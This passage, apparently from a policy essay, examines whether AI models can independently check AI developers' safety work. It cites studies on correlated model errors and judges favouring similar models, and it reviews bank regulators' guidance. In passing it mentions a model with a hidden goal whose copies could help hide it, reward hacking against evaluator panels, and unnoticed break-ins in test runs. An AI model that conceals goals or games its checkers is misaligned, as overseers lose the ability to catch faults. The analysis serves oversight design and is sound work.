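Appointing trustees without equity may not be enough to restrain leaders who profit from risk. These trustees don't gain when a risky launch succeeds, but they may be unable to make their decisions stick. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity when they voted to remove the chief executive in 2023, and he was reinstated within five days.

The old OpenAI board's independence from profit may have made its members more willing to act, but it gave them no way to check what Altman told them and no leverage over staff who owned equity. Trustees would be stronger with their own investigators, a successor ready to take over, and evidence they could show employees on the first day. WilmerHale's finding that the old board made no full inquiry suggests better preparation might have changed the outcome, though 700 employees with valuable shares and another employer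 ready to hire them would have been hard to persuade.

Trustees without equity can also be wrong, and nobody with money at stake would have much reason to correct them. A salary and a fixed term would reduce trustees' temptation to please the company, but someone must still choose their successors.

#### What about everyone else's models?

A developer could adopt all four remedies while another adopted none. Lawmakers could remove some of the reason to hurry by requiring every developer to pass the same safety test before launching a model. The regulator would need to run the test itself instead of accepting the company's result. It would also need to test models that companies use only internally, because an executive planning a coup would have no reason to launch the model. The rule would not cover developers in other countries unless their governments agreed to something similar.

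## What changes when AI systems do the work of each line?

AI could let the second and third lines check far more of a developer's work. But if similar models did the work of all three lines, they would tend to miss the same faults, because AI models share many of their errors even when different companies build them. American bank regulators have published guidance on models and on AI this year, but none of it sets binding rules for AI that checks other AI. A developer could regain some independence by using different models, having people check samples, and preventing the audited teams from controlling the auditing system.

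### Three lines with one blind spot

Suppose each of the three lines misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of faults (0.1³) get past all three.

Now suppose half of each line's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Of the 10,000 faults, 500 fall in the blind spot, and every line misses all of them. Each line also misses 500 of the other 9,500, but these misses are independent, so only one or two of those faults get past all three. About 501 faults, or 5%, now get through. That is fifty times as many as before, although each line still catches 90%.

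If all three lines share a blind spot, 500 would still get through even if the lines caught everything outside it, or if a fourth line with the same blind spot were added. Human lines can share a blind spot too, as UBS's did with super-senior CDOs, so it matters how much the AI models' blind spots overlap.

### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

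Errors overlapped more between two models from the same company than between other pairs, and also more between two accurate models, regardless of who built them. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers instead of the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after adjusting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The researchers had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers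 accounted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They couldn't establish why, and they used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from auditing a safety test.

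*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to checking. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better response in 400 pairs where the researchers knew the right choice. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If two independent judges each had an error rate of 8%, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases.

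The three judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues estimate that *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
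|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models made the panel much more independent, but its votes were slightly less accurate than those of the three best models. A developer choosing AI checkers therefore faces the same trade-off between independence and information as a bank choosing a risk officer.

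Majority voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions had a correct answer from at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model. A safety function could instead let any one checker stop a release, though this would cause more false alarms.

Replacing people with AI may make the three lines' errors overlap more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is rough.

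### What bank regulators say

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money by relying on a flawed or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to assess their models both individually and together, because shared assumptions, data or methods can make several fail at once. It also calls for "effective challenge" from independent experts.

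Both ideas apply naturally to AI checkers, but a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI (which produces text or code) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks itself) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, banks must still manage the risks of generative and agentic AI under regulators' general expectations, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

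The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models but criticizes regulators for removing it without a replacement. It also warns that when AI agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use "super intelligence", the agency's term for what most people call AI. The framework has sixteen components, including internal audit, independent challenge and human oversight. The OCC suggests matching controls to the harm a failure could cause, rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts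 documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of human oversight in the framework: a person can approve each action before the AI takes it, or monitor the AI with the authority and practical ability to step in. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. An examiner can ask who checks a bank's AI auditor, but a poor answer doesn't break any rule in the framework. Neither document applies to AI developers.

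### A developer whose own model does all three jobs

Suppose a developer's own model writes the filter that blocks harmful requests, and doesn't account for users who split a request across several messages. The safety function asks the same model to write 1,000 test requests. None of them are split, and the filter blocks 992. Internal audit then has the model draft the audit report. The model compares the tests with the filter's specification, finds that they match, and recommends no changes.

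Protecting the jobs and pay of the safety head and the chief auditor wouldn't help here, because neither has noticed anything to object to.

AI-drafted audits may have their own weaknesses. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors compared working papers by AI agents with papers by human auditors. The agents sometimes searched only the most obvious document, judged their sources poorly and avoided leaving items open. Avoiding open items is a serious flaw in a third line, because auditors sometimes need to report that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

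A model with a hidden goal would be more dangerous than one with a blind spot. Copies of it in the other two lines would probably have the same goal and might help conceal it.

### What would independence require, and what would it cost?

#### Different models

The developer could use another company's model in the second or third line, but it would have to show its code and test results to a competitor's system, and perhaps give that system access to an unreleased model. Running an open model on its own computers would protect those secrets, but the open model would probably be a weaker checker, and some weak checkers are useless. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes a trial of seven cheap models, three of which never raised a concern in 300 calls.

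It is unclear how much it helps to use a model from another company as the checker. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with each other. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) found that, on scientific code, an auditor model from another company flagged 88% of the faulty programs, while the model that had written them flagged 41%. But the outside auditor also flagged 69% of the correct programs, compared with 27% for the model that wrote them, so much of the difference may be due to the outside auditor being stricter.

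More checkers also mean more false alarms. On general-purpose code, eight readings by one outside auditor caught 30% of the faults that had survived earlier tests and flagged 16% of correct programs. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48% and flagged 36%. At these rates, if a developer made 10,000 code changes and 500 were faulty, the twenty readings would catch 91 more faults than the eight and raise 1,900 more false alarms. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, that would add about five hours of work for each extra fault caught.

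Ordinary software can provide an independent check more cheaply. Dong tested a program that traces every number in a report back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that didn't match their sources, but none of the 25 whose sources contained the same errors. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

A model could also write its checks in two formal languages. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), this cut the rate of shared errors from 25% to 22% on one set of problems and from 10% to 6% on another.

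Even a very different model may miss a fault if the specification doesn't define what the program should do. Dong had two AI raters examine 57 faults that auditors from three model families had all missed. The raters judged that the specification left the correct behaviour undefined in 44 of them. The raters could be wrong in similar ways themselves, but a clearer specification might help more with faults like these than another auditor would.

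#### People who check samples

A panel of AI judges alone can't reveal an error that all its members endorse, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. The developer needs some judgments from outside the panel, which people can provide by checking a random sample of the work the AI lines have approved.

If 1% of approved changes contain a fault that a careful person would spot, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample at an hour per change takes two people about a month. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample must be ten times as large. But a shared blind spot tends to produce the same kind of fault repeatedly, so once someone finds one split request that gets past the filter, the safety function can test for thousands of others.

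People who see the AI's verdict first may simply agree with it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which is about doctors who use AI, recommends recording the doctor's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then counting the cases that both got wrong. Doctors and models share errors too, and showing that two checkers don't takes many cases. In the paper's example, a pair with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A developer could feasibly find some shared errors, but it would need far more cases to show that its people and models err independently.

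#### Separate control of the auditing system

An AI auditor has no bonus or career to protect, but a manager who dislikes its findings can rewrite its instructions, retrain it or replace it. When Dong added one sentence telling an AI auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs on a single reading, up from 10. A product team that could edit the instructions could delete such a sentence shortly before a launch.

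The chief auditor should therefore control the third line's model, instructions and computing power, and the head of the safety function should control the second line's. Two features of the system Dong studied would help. Its AI auditor can't overrule an ordinary software check that fails, and each approval records which version of the instructions the auditor used.

Separate control of the auditing system means paying for engineers and chips that the product teams already have. The system may also fall behind, because the people who know most about a new model are usually the ones who built it. If the chief auditor relies on them to set up the system for each release, it is not really under separate control.

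### Could AI checkers still do better than people?

The best argument for AI checkers is that people never look at most of the work. An auditor who read a 1% sample of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would probably have missed all six break-ins, but an AI system could read every run. Even if it recognised each break-in only 30% of the time, it would have an 88% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7⁶), provided its misses were independent. If all six were of a kind it could not recognise, it would catch none. If it flagged 1% of the harmless runs, people would have about 1,400 of them to review.

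A copy of the model that did the work can find real mistakes in it. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate sessions of the same model audited an AI analyst and disproved its central claim about a trial run. The researchers still added checks by a different model family, because copies of one model might overlook the same problems.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) published a similar argument about bank supervisors. Examinations take so much labour that supervisors struggle to prioritise big problems over small ones, and automated monitoring could handle the checklist items. The OCC also accepts in its framework that AI with adequate controls can strengthen risk management.

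The shared-blind-spot example suggests how to weigh capacity against independence. Suppose three human lines each independently miss 10% of the faults in the work they check, but the second and third lines have time to check only a fifth of the work. Each of those two lines then misses 82% of all faults, so 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 6.7%, get past all three. The AI lines, which check everything but share a blind spot, let through 5%. If people without the blind spot also checked a fifth of what the AI lines had approved, the figure would fall to 4.1%. It would fall further once those people found a pattern in the missed faults and had the AI search for it.

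These numbers depend on how large the blind spot is. If it accounted for 80% of each AI line's misses, 8% of faults would get through, and the overstretched human lines would catch more. A developer that had already replaced its human reviewers would struggle to find out how large the blind spot was.
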